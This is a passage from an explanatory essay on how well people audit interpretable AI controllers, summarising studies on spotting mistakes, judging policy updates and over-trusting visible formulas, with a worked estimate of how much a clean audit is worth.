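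Khanna and colleagues write that people in the review group were almost six times as likely to find any particular mistake. That figure is an odds ratio, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. Judging by average recall, people in the review group found about three times as many mistakes.

Both groups saw the same explanation, so the improvement came from the procedure. Which part of the procedure mattered is less clear. The review group also spent more time on the task, and the other group might have narrowed the gap a little if they had searched for as long. People whose labels mentioned ideas from AI, arithmetic or the game found more mistakes, but this may be because careful people write better labels and also find more mistakes. The study had no group without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanation contributed.

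Even with the procedure, people missed more than three-quarters of the mistakes. They knew that the agent would lose and that they were looking for problems, and the researchers had already narrowed the predictions to a part that contained all ten mistakes. Sessions lasted only two hours, which probably wasn't long enough. A real auditor would have more time but would not know where to look or whether there were any mistakes.

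### Did the update make it better?

Engineers retrain controllers, so auditors often have to compare a new version with the old one. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested how well people do this. An agent moved around a small grid. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red one, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step.

In each of five rounds, people watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. Software then offered them another ready-made policy that fitted their corrections as closely as possible. Most of them saw the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. The 280 participants were in four groups:

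- The first saw no comparison, and the update took effect automatically.
- The second saw both policies on the board they had just corrected.
- The third saw both on a randomly chosen board.
- The fourth saw both on the board where their scores differed most.

The researchers judged each update by its average score over 18 boards. In the first group, 65 per cent of the updates were improvements. When an update was harmful, people who saw the board with the biggest difference rejected it 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected rejected it 42.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

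The familiar board misled people because the corrections often worked there. People who saw that board accepted 89.8 per cent of the updates that improved play on it, while people who saw the board with the biggest difference accepted 77.7 per cent of those updates. But improvement on the familiar board didn't show whether an update improved play elsewhere. At the cooling plant, a technician who complained about one hot Tuesday could watch the new version handle that Tuesday perfectly and learn nothing about how it performs in January.

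People were about equally satisfied with both kinds of demonstration (4.98 and 4.90 on the same scale), and even rated the familiar board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Satisfaction was again a poor indicator of whether an explanation helped people decide.

To find the most revealing board, the winning method used the same scoring rule that defined a good policy. Engineers who have that rule can calculate which version is better without asking anyone. People's judgement matters when no formula captures everything they want. The software would then need another way to choose boards, which the experiment did not test. It might look for situations where the two policies act most differently.

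A single striking case can also mislead. Suppose an update gains 10 points on one board and loses 1 point on each of the other 17. It is worse by 7 points overall, but someone shown only the board with the biggest difference would see a large improvement. Showing the largest gain and the largest loss together would be safer.

### When a visible rule hides a mistake

The strongest evidence against relying on transparency comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). It reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated what flats had sold for, nearly all with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula. The simplest formula used the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and added $350,000 for each bathroom.

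People who saw this short formula were better at predicting the model's prices, but no better at using its advice on ordinary flats. The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model gave a very high price. An invented flat has no true price, but hardly anyone would pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the cause of the mistake.

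This happened in three of the four experiments. In the other one, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the formula made no clear difference. In the last experiment, some people saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms. They corrected the price more, and those with the formula did about as well as those without it. The most likely explanation is that people busy with the formula paid less attention to the flat.

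These participants were members of the public estimating prices, not engineers running a plant, and experts may not make the same mistake. But much like plant operators, they had to look at one recommendation, decide whether to accept it, and notice when the case was unusual.

The researchers had used the same formula to see that the model overpriced bathrooms, and they designed a flat to exploit this weakness. They say this would have been harder with a hidden model. So the formula helped the people who studied it beforehand but hindered those who had to judge one flat after another. For the cooling plant, this suggests giving the full tree to the auditor, while a technician might be better served by a short message that this combination of temperature and load never occurred in training.

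It also matters for regulation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation calls for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in algorithmic decisions. A formula with its coefficients surely qualifies, but a company could provide it in full and the people receiving it might still be less likely to notice a bad decision.

### How much a clean audit is worth

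If an auditor finds a bad rule and a test confirms it, the controller has a fault. If the auditor finds nothing, the strength of that result as evidence that the controller has no faults depends on how often the auditor detects faults that are present.

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a controller contains one serious mistake. An auditor who finds such mistakes 23 per cent of the time, the average in the review group, reports nothing. The chance that the mistake is there is now

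(0.5 × 0.77) ÷ (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5) = 0.44

The audit has lowered the engineer's estimate only from 50 to 44 per cent. Five auditors working independently would lower it to about 21 per cent if they all found nothing. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to find and the auditors would tend to miss the same ones.

Few organisations know how often their auditors find faults. They could measure this by planting some, as Chris Olah's team did in an auditing game with image networks. At the cooling plant, an engineer could change one threshold in a copy of the tree, so that the second chiller starts at 95 per cent load instead of 60, and see which auditors notice. The result would be a rough guide at best, because training can produce faults that nobody would think to plant, such as playing Pong by watching the opponent.

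Auditors also need to know what a good rule looks like. The Pong tree looked suspicious because everyone knows that the game is about hitting the ball. Google's operators would have found it harder to judge a rule that made the cooling water colder than normal in winter. Before anyone had tried it, the rule could have been a discovery or a mistake, and they could not have found out which by reading it more carefully. If auditors removed every rule they could not explain, they would remove discoveries as well as faults.
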